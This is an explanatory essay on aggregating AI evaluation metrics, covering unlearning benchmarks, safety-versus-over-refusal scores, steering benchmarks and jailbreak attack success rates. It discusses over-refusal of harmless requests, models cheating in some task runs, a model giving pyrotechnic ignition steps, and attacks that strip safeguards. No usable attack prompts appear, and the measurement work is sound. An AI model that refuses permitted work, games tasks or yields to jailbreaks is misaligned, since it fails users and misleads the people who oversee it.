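MUSE, another widely used benchmark, covers news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures how much of the text a model was meant to forget it can still repeat word for word, how many facts from that text it still knows, how much it leaks about what was in its training data, and how useful it remains. It also tests whether a method can handle large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. The privacy metric's target is zero, but researchers usually treat lower scores for repeated text and remembered facts as better, however low they go.

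On the news articles, Cong and colleagues highlight that EASE reduced word-for-word repetition to 13.08, compared with 29.14 for NPO, a lead of 16 points. But the ideal is the retrained model's score of 20.16. EASE is 7.1 points below that and NPO is 9.0 points above it, so EASE is closer by only 1.9 points.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far an unlearned model's answers are from the retrained model's. It measures this gap on the forget set, the retain set and a separate test set, then combines the three gaps into one score. A method therefore loses credit for forgetting too much as well as too little, and cannot score better than the retrained model.

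## Weighing refusals of harmful requests against refusals of harmless ones

Ideally, a model should refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one. This standard is simpler than the one for unlearning, where researchers can compare a method's results with a model retrained without the data. No model in the comparisons below meets both goals, and training a model to refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more harmless ones too. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that no framework exists for handling trade-offs between goals such as safety and accuracy. Each paper or index therefore has its own way of combining the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

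### One F1 score and three rankings

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 score of 97.1 for a model trained with OpenAI's new method, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of answers with no disallowed content and the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings and scores new answers during further training. Mu and colleagues used a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a separate safety score. They broke the behaviour they wanted into yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or judgmental language about the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and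 the safety score is a weighted sum of these estimates. They fitted the weights so that the total score ranks a good refusal above a preachy one, and a preachy one above a harmful answer. People had to label only 518 answers.

The researchers compared this model with the one trained on human safety ratings and with a "helpful-only" model that had no safety training. Members of the team graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them:

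| Model | No disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% (3rd) | 98.13% (1st) | 95.8 (2nd) |
| Human feedback | 100.00% (1st) | 84.70% (3rd) | 91.7 (3rd) |
| Rule-based | 97.27% (2nd) | 97.01% (2nd) | 97.1 (1st) |

The models rank in exactly the opposite order on safety and on avoiding over-refusal, so no model beats another on both. The rule-based model comes second on both and first on F1. The model with no safety training scores 4.1 points higher on F1 than the one trained on human safety ratings, so if F1 is the measure of success, the human safety data made the model worse.

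The abstract compares the new method with the weaker of the two baselines. The new method leads the stronger one, the helpful-only model, by 1.3 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of that lead is about √(0.7² + 0.8²) = 1.1 points, so the lead could be due to chance. In an automated evaluation on other prompts, the lead was 2.3 points, about two standard errors.

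The rule-based model also wins if F1 is replaced with a weighted arithmetic mean, as long as safety carries between 24% and 82% of the weight (calculated from the published scores). In the automated evaluation the range is 29% to 67%, so a team that weighted safety a little more than twice as heavily as over-refusal would choose the human-feedback model.

The rule-based model's F1 advantage over the human-feedback model almost disappears on public prompts. Both models were tested on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of prompts that merely sound dangerous. The human-feedback model responded safely to 99.82% of the unsafe prompts and answered 95.5% of the harmless ones, while the rule-based model responded safely to 96.03% and answered 99.5%. Their F1 scores, calculated from these published figures,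 are 97.6 and 97.7. In a weighted average of the two rates, the human-feedback model scores higher if safety has more than 51% of the weight. The paper says these results show similar trends, which is true of the direction of each difference but not of the size of the F1 lead.

The same prompts show that dominance can depend on a single answer. By the researchers' own classifier, the rule-based and helpful-only models each answered 99.5% of the harmless prompts, and the rule-based model was far safer (96.03% to 69.34%), so it dominates. By XSTest's standard classifier, the helpful-only model answered 100% and the rule-based model 99.5%, a difference of one answer in 198, so the rule-based model no longer dominates.

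### Claims to be better on both sides

Some of OpenAI's later papers claim more than a better balance. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's announcement says its o1 model "achieves a Pareto improvement on both under- and overrefusals" compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

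The chart supporting OpenAI's claim of a Pareto improvement uses one benchmark on each side, XSTest for over-refusal and StrongREJECT for attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests. OpenAI reports that o1 did much better across a range of other safety tests, but a Pareto improvement on two benchmarks doesn't imply one on all of them. The chart also compares finished models, and o1 reasons at length before answering while GPT-4o does not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of teaching the rules from the effect of giving a model time to think.

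The caption to the same chart says that the o1 models "advance the Pareto frontier". The frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates, and being on it proves little. All three models in the F1 table are on the frontier in that comparison, including the one with no safety training. A model that refuses everything is also on the frontier, unless some other model also refuses every harmful request. *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, a more recent paper, likewise claims that its method "achieves the Pareto frontier", but it also makes a claim more worth checking, that the method improves safety while reducing over-refusal.

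Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, made a narrower claim and tested it better. OpenAI had previously trained models to comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to want. Its o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question sounded technical, but refused when the question was reworded slightly and sounded malicious. In safe-completion training, scores are based on the answer instead of the request. Answers that break the safety policy are penalised, more heavily for severe violations, and other answers are rewarded for helpfulness, including refusals that offer useful alternatives. GPT-5, which was trained this way, declined to give the figures needed for ignition but pointed the user to safety standards and certified equipment.

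The researchers trained two versions of one model that differed only in this part of the training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, sampled four answers to each, and reported results separately for benign, dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful applications) and malicious requests. In the controlled comparison, safety improved on dual-use requests and was "similar" on the other two kinds. Whether that amounts to dominance depends on how large a loss still counts as similar, which a non-inferiority margin would have specified.

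Yuan and colleagues measured helpfulness only on answers graded safe, because they didn't want to give a model credit for helping someone build a bomb. This is reasonable, but it means that the two models' helpfulness scores cover different answers. Suppose the old model receives 100 dual-use requests. It refuses 40 (rated 1 out of 4 for helpfulness), answers 40 fully and safely (rated 4), and answers 20 fully but unsafely (also rated 4). Its average helpfulness is (40 × 1 + 40 × 4)/80 = 2.5 on safe answers and 2.8 on all answers. If the new model gives 95 safe, partial answers with an average rating of 2.6 and 5 unsafe ones rated 4, it averages 2.6 on safe answers and 2.67 on all answers. The new model is then more helpful than the old one on safe answers but less helpful overall. A claim of improvement on both safety and helpfulness can thus depend on counting only safe answers towards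 helpfulness.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) varies the apparent intent behind a request while keeping the underlying task the same. Some models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across matched versions of one task, changed their behaviour after minor rewording, or gave unsafe answers even when they avoided specifics. A model can improve on both average rates and still have these faults.

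### What a model that refuses everything would score

Mu and colleagues accidentally trained such a model. Their first human-feedback model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and had a "perfect" safety score. Annotators had supplied an example of a bad refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. This happened even though human safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The team then replaced some of the examples with refusals rated as bad and trained a second model, which is the one in the table above.

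A model with this failure gets an F1 score of zero, because a harmonic mean is zero when either component is zero. The same model scores much higher on current safety indices.

The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 combines five evaluations, four adapted from public ones and one built in-house to test whether refusals hold up against common tricks. The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. Its average gives refusing harmful requests a weight w of more than 50%, so a model that refuses everything scores w and a model that answers everything scores 1 − w. The model that refuses everything can't beat any good model, but the extra weight on refusals still raises its score.

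The weight matters most between neighbours in the ranking. A refusal-weighted mean changes steadily as w changes, so the change in w that makes two models swap places is

lead in the index / (difference in refusals + difference in harmless requests answered)

when each model is ahead on one of the two. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, while B manages 95% and 97%. With two thirds of the weight on refusals, B leads by 95.67 to 95.33. The weight has to move by 0.33/(3 + 7) = 0.033, from 66.7% to 70%, for A to draw level. At 75%, A leads by 96.0 to 95.5.

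Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without separate safety classifiers. This reflects what someone trying to misuse each model would face, but a gap in results between the two classes may come from the filters around a model as well as from its training.

In HELM Safety, a collection of five benchmarks assembled by Kaiyom and colleagues, only XSTest includes harmless requests. Stanford AIMS's pages on the benchmarks list 450 prompts for *XSTest*, 400 for *HarmBench*, 995 for *Anthropic Red Team* and 100 for *SimpleSafetyTests*. Of the XSTest prompts, 250 are harmless and 200 are unsafe prompts that resemble them. The prompts in the other three are all harmful or adversarial. The fifth benchmark, BBQ, tests for social bias. A model that refuses everything would be right on 44% of XSTest (200/450) and 100% of the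 other three, which averages 86% across the four benchmarks. Pooling the prompts instead would give 87% (1,695/1,945).

MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses grades instead of an average. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard and compares a system's rate of violating answers with that of a reference system made from existing models:

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers |
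| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The grade counts only violations, so a model that refused everything would be Excellent. A relative grade also depends on the reference system. If that system gives violating answers 4% of the time, a model at 1.9% is Very good. If MLCommons later chose a reference with a rate of 3%, the same model would be Good. Models with very different violation rates can also get the same grade. With a reference rate of 4%, models at 2.1% and 5.9% are both Good. But buyers can understand the label without knowing whether 2% is a lot.

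Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, reports each metric separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it lists a 5.7% chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks the safeguards, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and cheating in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Because the tracker doesn't combine these figures into a total, it doesn't have to decide how much each should count, and readers who care only about biological misuse can ignore the rest. Readers still form overall verdicts, though. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), a news report on what appears to be this tracker, describes open models as "faring worst" in its headline.

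### The mix of prompts is a weight

When an evaluator pools harmful and harmless prompts and reports the share of correct responses, the result is

h × harmful requests refused + (1 − h) × harmless requests answered

where h is the share of harmful prompts in the test. This is a weighted mean whose weight somebody chose by collecting prompts. In the four HELM benchmarks, harmless prompts make up 250/1,945 = 13% of the total. If each benchmark counts equally, they get 250/450 of a quarter, or 14%. Either way, refusals have more than 85% of the weight. That is above the 82% at which the human-feedback model overtakes the rule-based one in the first table.

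*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports one safety average over five sets of prompts, one of which contains harmless requests. One reward model scored 93.0, 97.0, 96.1, 96.4 and 62.5 on the five sets. The plain mean is 89.0 but the published average is 89.7, so the sets don't count equally, which readers can't tell from the average alone.

At the extreme, a test has no harmless requests. 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the evaluation company Arena ranked 15 open-weight models. Arena went through 180,000 real conversations, picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, and ran each model on them in an isolated environment. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The report mentions no harmless tasks, so we can't tell from the figures whether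 the top model is better at recognising danger or just more reluctant to act.

The mix of harmful requests also affects how safe models look. Arena's 15 models complied with 18.9% of requests involving scams and 11.6% of those involving cyberattacks, so they would have looked safer on a test made up only of cyberattacks than on one made up only of scams.

Reporting two rates separately does not remove the problem if one of them mixes both kinds of prompt. This seems to have happened in the rule-based rewards paper, where Mu and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of all answers, including those to harmless requests, that contain no disallowed content. Their human evaluation had 283 harmless prompts and only 70 that called for a refusal. The published percentages and standard errors fit 330 graded answers for safety and 268 for over-refusal. If those counts are right, the helpful-only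 model gave 21 unsafe answers, the rule-based model 9 and the human-feedback model none.

A model rarely gives a dangerous answer to a harmless question, so most of the 330 answers tell us little about safety and push every model's rate towards 100%. Suppose all the unsafe answers came from the remaining 330 − 268 = 62 prompts. The rates on harmful requests alone are then (calculated from the inferred counts):

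| Model | Safe on harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 41/62 = 66.1% | 98.1% | 79.0 |
| Human feedback | 62/62 = 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based | 53/62 = 85.5% | 97.0% | 90.9 |

The human-feedback model now comes first, and the helpful-only model drops from second to a distant last. The assumption is the least favourable one for the rule-based model. If one of its nine unsafe answers was a response to a harmless prompt, it regains the lead by less than 0.1 points, and if several were, it leads clearly. But the original gap of 5.4 points depends heavily on measuring safety on prompts that were about four fifths harmless. Each unsafe answer lowered a model's safety by 0.3 percentage points in the published score, but would have lowered it by 1.6 if only the harmful prompts had been counted.

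The ratio of harmful to harmless prompts also acts as a weight during training. When Mu and colleagues changed this ratio, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A team that trains and tests on the same mix may therefore find that its method balances the two well.

### How much more should refusals count?

The usual argument for giving more weight to refusals of harmful requests is that answering a harmful request can do more damage than refusing a harmless one. Someone whose harmless question is refused can rephrase it or look elsewhere, whereas a useful answer about making a weapon could contribute to deaths. Artificial Analysis gives a version of this argument, saying that its index prioritises refusals because of the nature of the harms it starts with. These harms are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, such as those involving child safety or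 weapons of mass destruction.

Severity alone doesn't fix the weight, because harmless requests are far more common. Let q be the share of real requests that are harmful, and suppose one harmful answer is as bad as H needless refusals. The weight on refusals that minimises the total expected damage is

w = qH/(qH + 1 − q)

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, giving equal weight to the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones implies that one harmful answer is as bad as 999 needless refusals, not that the two errors are equally bad. Putting two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests raises that number to 1,998.

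If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, the formula and the adjusted rates in the last table imply that the human-feedback model would give about 145 fewer harmful answers than the rule-based model but refuse about 123,000 more harmless requests. Choosing the human-feedback model makes sense only if one harmful answer is worse than roughly 850 needless refusals.

That figure is too high for ordinary use, because the harmless prompts in the test look dangerous, and even a cautious model seldom refuses an ordinary request such as one for a recipe. If only one harmless request in 100 resembles the test prompts, and the model answers all the others, the number of extra refusals falls from 123,000 to 1,230, and the break-even point from 850 to about 8.5. Many people would accept 8 or 9 needless refusals to prevent one answer that helps a criminal. The disagreement over weights is therefore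 partly about how many users have harmful aims and how often innocent users ask something that sounds alarming, neither of which benchmarks measure.

The severity argument may also not apply to most of what refusal benchmarks count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail and ignore severity. A hateful joke and a recipe for a nerve agent then count as one failure each, so a heavier weight justified by the second also applies to the first. Refusal rates are also only a proxy for real-world outcomes, according to the review. If the user can find the same information in a library, a refusal prevents little. Yuan and colleagues report that the failures that remained with safe-completions were less severe, a benefit that a refusal rate doesn't measure. Weighting each failure by its severity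 would address the argument more directly than putting a larger weight on all refusals.

Needless refusals can also do harm. The people most likely to ask questions that sound dangerous include nurses, security engineers and people worried about a suicidal friend. Refusing them may leave a system unpatched or prevent them from helping someone. Giving more weight to refusals of harmful requests is easiest to defend for requests that nobody has a good reason to make, and hardest for dual-use ones. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. It plans to add more nuanced harms later, but its stated reason for its weighting will not automatically apply to them.

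## Rules applied to each response or each attempt

The comparisons so far averaged each metric over many responses and then combined the averages. A team can instead combine the scores for each response and then average the combined scores. Suppose a judge scores two responses from 0 to 2 on two criteria, giving (2, 0) and (0, 2). Averaging each criterion first gives 1 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1. Taking the harmonic mean within each response first gives 0 for both, because a harmonic mean is zero when any score is zero, so the final average is 0.

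Averaging each criterion across responses and then taking the harmonic mean gives a result at least as high as taking each response's harmonic mean and then averaging, because one response's strength can offset another's weakness. The two orders give the same result if each response scores equally on all its criteria. With an arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference.

People who need an answer that is both safe and useful read one response at a time, so a score meant to reflect their experience should combine the criteria within each response. Separate averages for each criterion are better for finding out what a method does badly. The refusal rates in the previous section can't be combined within a response, because no request is both harmful and harmless.

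### Prompting against sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) combines the criteria within each response. The benchmark compares ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. One way is steering, which changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it writes. The direction of the change can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each ideally representing one understandable concept.

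The researchers tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they drew ten ordinary instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how closely it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. Each response's score is the harmonic mean of its three ratings. The table gives the average score and the share of concepts on which each method beat the sparse autoencoder, with ties counted as half a win.

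| Method | Average score | Win rate against autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (another model writes an instruction to include the concept) | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean (the difference between average activations with and without the concept) | 0.239 | 58.7% |
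| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SSV (a steering vector trained directly on example responses) | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that prompting beats every steering method and that sparse autoencoders are not competitive. They attributed the autoencoders' poor results partly to their feature labels, which other language models wrote automatically and which often describe single words rather than broader ideas.

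A response scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0, and otherwise 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The autoencoder's average was 0.165, so at most 16.5% of its responses got above zero on all three criteria. Prompting averaged 0.894, so at least 44.7% of its responses did (0.894/2), which is at least 2.7 times the autoencoder's share (calculated from the published scores).

The win rates also show how unevenly the autoencoder's successes were spread. At one layer of the smaller model, SSV had an average score of 0.001 but a win rate of 32.0%. A method that almost always scores zero can rarely win outright, so nearly all of the 32% must come from ties at zero. The autoencoder therefore scored zero on about 64% of the concepts at that layer. Its average of 0.151 came from the other 36%, where it averaged about 0.42 (again calculated from the published scores).

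### Choosing better features

If most features do nothing useful, choosing them better could change the result. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an output score, which measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour the words associated with it. They kept only features with high scores. The table compares their results on the larger Gemma model with those from AxBench.

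| Result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, autoencoder | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| AxBench, ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| AxBench, prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench and the best score of any steering method at layer 31. But compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering raised scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from AxBench's 0.140 to their 0.470 was present before filtering. They suggest that their unfiltered scores may differ from AxBench's because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

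Another likely cause of the gap is the order of aggregation. According to their appendix, Arad and colleagues averaged each criterion over a concept's five test responses and then took the harmonic mean of those averages. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response first and then averages. The order can make a large difference. Suppose five responses get these ratings for concept, instruction and fluency: (2, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2), (0, 2, 2), (0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1). A zero on any criterion makes a response's harmonic mean zero, so only the last response scores above zero and AxBench's order gives 1/5 = 0.2. In the other order, the criterion averages are 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8, and their harmonic mean is 1.02. Arad and colleagues also used a different judge model, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the gap comes from the order.

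The filter still helps, because the filtered and unfiltered features were scored in the same way. AxBench's main conclusion also holds. Prompting scored 1.075 and 1.072 under the stricter order, and the more lenient order could only have raised those scores, while the filtered autoencoder scored 0.546 and 0.470 under the lenient order. The claim that the filtered autoencoder beats ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is much weaker, because it compares the autoencoder's 0.470 under the lenient order with ReFT-r1's 0.401 under the strict one.

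A filter also removes concepts from the test, whereas AxBench's other methods were tested on all 500. If a dropped concept counts as a zero, filtering at layer 20 scores higher than using no filter only if the filter keeps more than 0.293/0.546 = 54% of the concepts. At layer 31 the threshold is 82% (calculated from the published scores). Dropping concepts is harmless if a developer can use another method for them, but then the filtered score applies only to the concepts that remain.

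*From Input to Output* (2026) addresses this by measuring the average score at every level of coverage (the share of concepts kept). It introduces a filter in which a language model judges each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it does to the output. On the smaller Gemma model, the area under the score-coverage curve was 30.5% larger with this filter than with Arad and colleagues' filter, and 23.2% larger than with no filter. Averaged over all levels of coverage, Arad and colleagues' filter therefore did about 6% worse than no filter on this model (1.232/1.305 = 0.944). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that the same filter did help on three models, but that selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next word helped more.

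Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the automatic labels by matching features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept AxBench's order of aggregation. On several forums, their features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. However, the new labels also changed the concepts being tested. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are simpler, so a fair comparison would have to test LoRA on the new concepts too.

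Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some responses that clearly matched the concept. Such mistakes lower the score more when the criteria are combined within each response than when each criterion is first averaged across responses. If one of five perfect responses wrongly gets a 0 for the concept, the score falls from 2 to 1.6 with the first method and to 1.85 with the second.

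### Reporting side effects separately

A response can mention the right concept, stay on topic and read well even if steering has made the model more biased or more likely to flatter. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for unintended effects only on instruction following and fluency. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as SteeringControl, looks for side effects on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour and reasoning. It reports two numbers for each method.

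Effectiveness measures the intended change as a share of the possible improvement. For a dataset whose score moves from y to y′, it is

(y′ − y)/(1 − y)

and the benchmark averages this over the target datasets. Going from 80% to 90% counts as 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap, while going from 20% to 30% counts as only 0.125.

Entanglement is the square root of the average squared change across the other datasets, so a few large shifts count for more than many small ones of the same total size. If one of 16 datasets shifts by 20 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is √(0.20²/16) = 0.05, the same as if all 16 had shifted by 5 points.

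Squaring also removes the direction of each change. When the researchers steered a Llama model to make fewer unsupported claims, one method also made it contradict its source material less often, and another made it contradict the material more often. Entanglement counts the improvement and the deterioration in the same way. That suits a developer who wants to avoid any unintended change, but a pass rule meant to prevent harm has to be based on the results for individual datasets.

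Siu and colleagues also give effectiveness divided by entanglement, and this ratio hides what the two separate numbers reveal. On the Qwen model, a method called LAT had a ratio of 8.4 for reducing bias, while a method called DIM had 4.6 for suppressing refusals. Yet DIM's effectiveness was above 50%, and no method exceeded 20% on bias. If steering half as strongly halves both the intended effect and the side effects, the ratio stays the same, so a method can score well while achieving very little. (Suppressing refusals is a test of how easily a model's safeguards come off, so high effectiveness there is bad news for safety.)

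Reporting effectiveness and side effects (entanglement) separately let the researchers see where a new version of steering was a clear improvement. They compared unrestricted steering with conditional steering, which intervenes only on prompts that resemble the target. For refusals, conditional steering was about as effective and had far fewer side effects, which they call a Pareto improvement. For bias it did worse, because it could not distinguish relevant prompts from ordinary ones. Even where both numbers improve, average entanglement can be low despite a large change on one dataset.

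*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which control must remain usable when prompts vary and the model's other abilities must stay intact. A demonstration on clean prompts alone would not meet this standard.

### When one success in many attempts counts

Rules can also combine repeated attempts at the same request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Some researchers allow one attempt per request, while others allow many and count the attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. The second method is an any-of-n rule applied to attempts instead of metrics, so the success rate rises with the number of attempts, K, just as false positives rise with the number of metrics. If attempts are independent, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance over 50 attempts. Suppose 5% of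 attempts succeed against defence A and 40% succeed against defence B. If A's developers allow 50 attempts and B's allow one, the published rates are 92% and 40%, so B looks much safer even though each attempt is eight times as likely to succeed against it.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks, where the newer attack had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. The older attack got one response per request. The newer one got 392, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. In their tests, success rates were only modestly lower when the scoring model, rather than the judge, picked the response. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. They liken the published comparison to judging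 a new drug by two-year survival and an old one by three-year survival.

With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the newer attack would need a success rate of only 0.56% per response to reach 89% (calculated from the published figure). The comparison therefore can't show which attack is more effective.

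### The resampling experiments

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts contribute to success rates by putting 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, collecting 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random.

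The two rates can diverge because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. If 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but almost every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. Greater randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-response rate, but a request that goes from 0% to 3% per response has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

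A second experiment gave a simple baseline about as many attempts as the attacks it was compared with. An earlier study had compared 17 attacks, each allowed about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline that sent each request unaltered and got only one response. On one of the safest models in that study, the best attack succeeded on 88% of requests, most of the others on less than 60%, and the baseline on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues instead sampled 50 baseline responses per request, at a setting that made them highly random, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. They used a different judge, so 83% and 88% are not directly comparable. The result still suggests that much of the attacks' apparent advantage came from the number of attempts, and that a new attack should have to beat a baseline given the same number of attempts.

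The order of aggregation also affects the success rate. Suppose three versions of an attack each work on a different third of the requests. If a request counts as a success if any version works on it, the success rate is 100%. If researchers calculate a rate for each version and report the highest, it is 33%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study used "Top-1" for the first measure and another used it for the second.

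### Conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are comparable, which rules out comparing a rate based on one attempt with a rate based on 392. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately measures its intended quantity.

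Validity can fail because the requests are not harmful. The study of 17 attacks reported success rates above 80% on requests about political activities, which it treated as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found one that would clearly break it if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials.

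It can also fail because the judge makes different mistakes on different models. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

true positive rate × a + false positive rate × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both measures 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of real successes on the first model and 90% on the second, with false alarm rates of 16% and 30%. In another study they cite, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, which put an attack's success at 24% on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet. Sonnet looked safer under a ChatGPT judge, which put the attack's success at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

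When a single flagged attempt counts as a successful attack, more attempts mean more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model tested with 50 attempts per request has an apparent attack success rate of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be useless under this rule.

Researchers can seldom fix these problems afterwards, because that requires detailed records of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining in advance what counts as success and under what conditions, checking that the requests fit that definition, and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. They exempt red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) done only to find examples of failure, because a single successful attack is then informative however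 many attempts it took.

### Which count to use

The single-attempt rate is the right one for estimating how often a model gives harmful answers when people ask once. It also predicts the number of harmful answers in a known volume of similar traffic.

An any-of-K rate instead measures whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. For the defender, this is an all-of-n rule, because the safeguards have to hold on every attempt. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts to 5%, a defence can let through at most about 0.1% of attempts. K should match the number of tries a real attacker would get. If a provider suspends accounts after five suspicious requests, any-of-5 is more informative than any-of-392, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

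The any-of-K rate also assumes that attackers can recognise a success. Someone who collects 50 sets of technical instructions, only one of them correct, may not know which to follow. The assumption is more reasonable for a request whose answer is easy to check.

The ranking of two defences can reverse as the number of attempts, K, grows. Suppose defence C lets every attempt through on 10% of requests and none on the rest, while D lets through 2% of attempts on every request. With one attempt, D looks better, at 2% against 10%. With 50 attempts, C is still at 10%, but D is at 64%. Reporting the success rate at several values of K shows readers where the ranking changes.

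### Noise in small test sets

Even when two studies use the same K, their results may be too noisy to compare. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some papers use as few as 40 prompts, often without explaining the selection. At 40 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of about 15 points either way (calculated here). According to Beyer and colleagues, key results in OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment would have been inconclusive at the 5% level if the company had used only public datasets.

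Making more attempts per prompt does not solve this, because an any-of-K rule counts all the attempts at one prompt as a single success or failure. A hundred prompts with 50 attempts each still give only 100 results.

Small technical choices also affect the measured success rate of an attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one Llama model under several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as conversation formatting and the model's numerical precision. With many attempts allowed, success rates ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%. One defence could therefore appear 14 percentage points better than another only because the two were tested under different setups.

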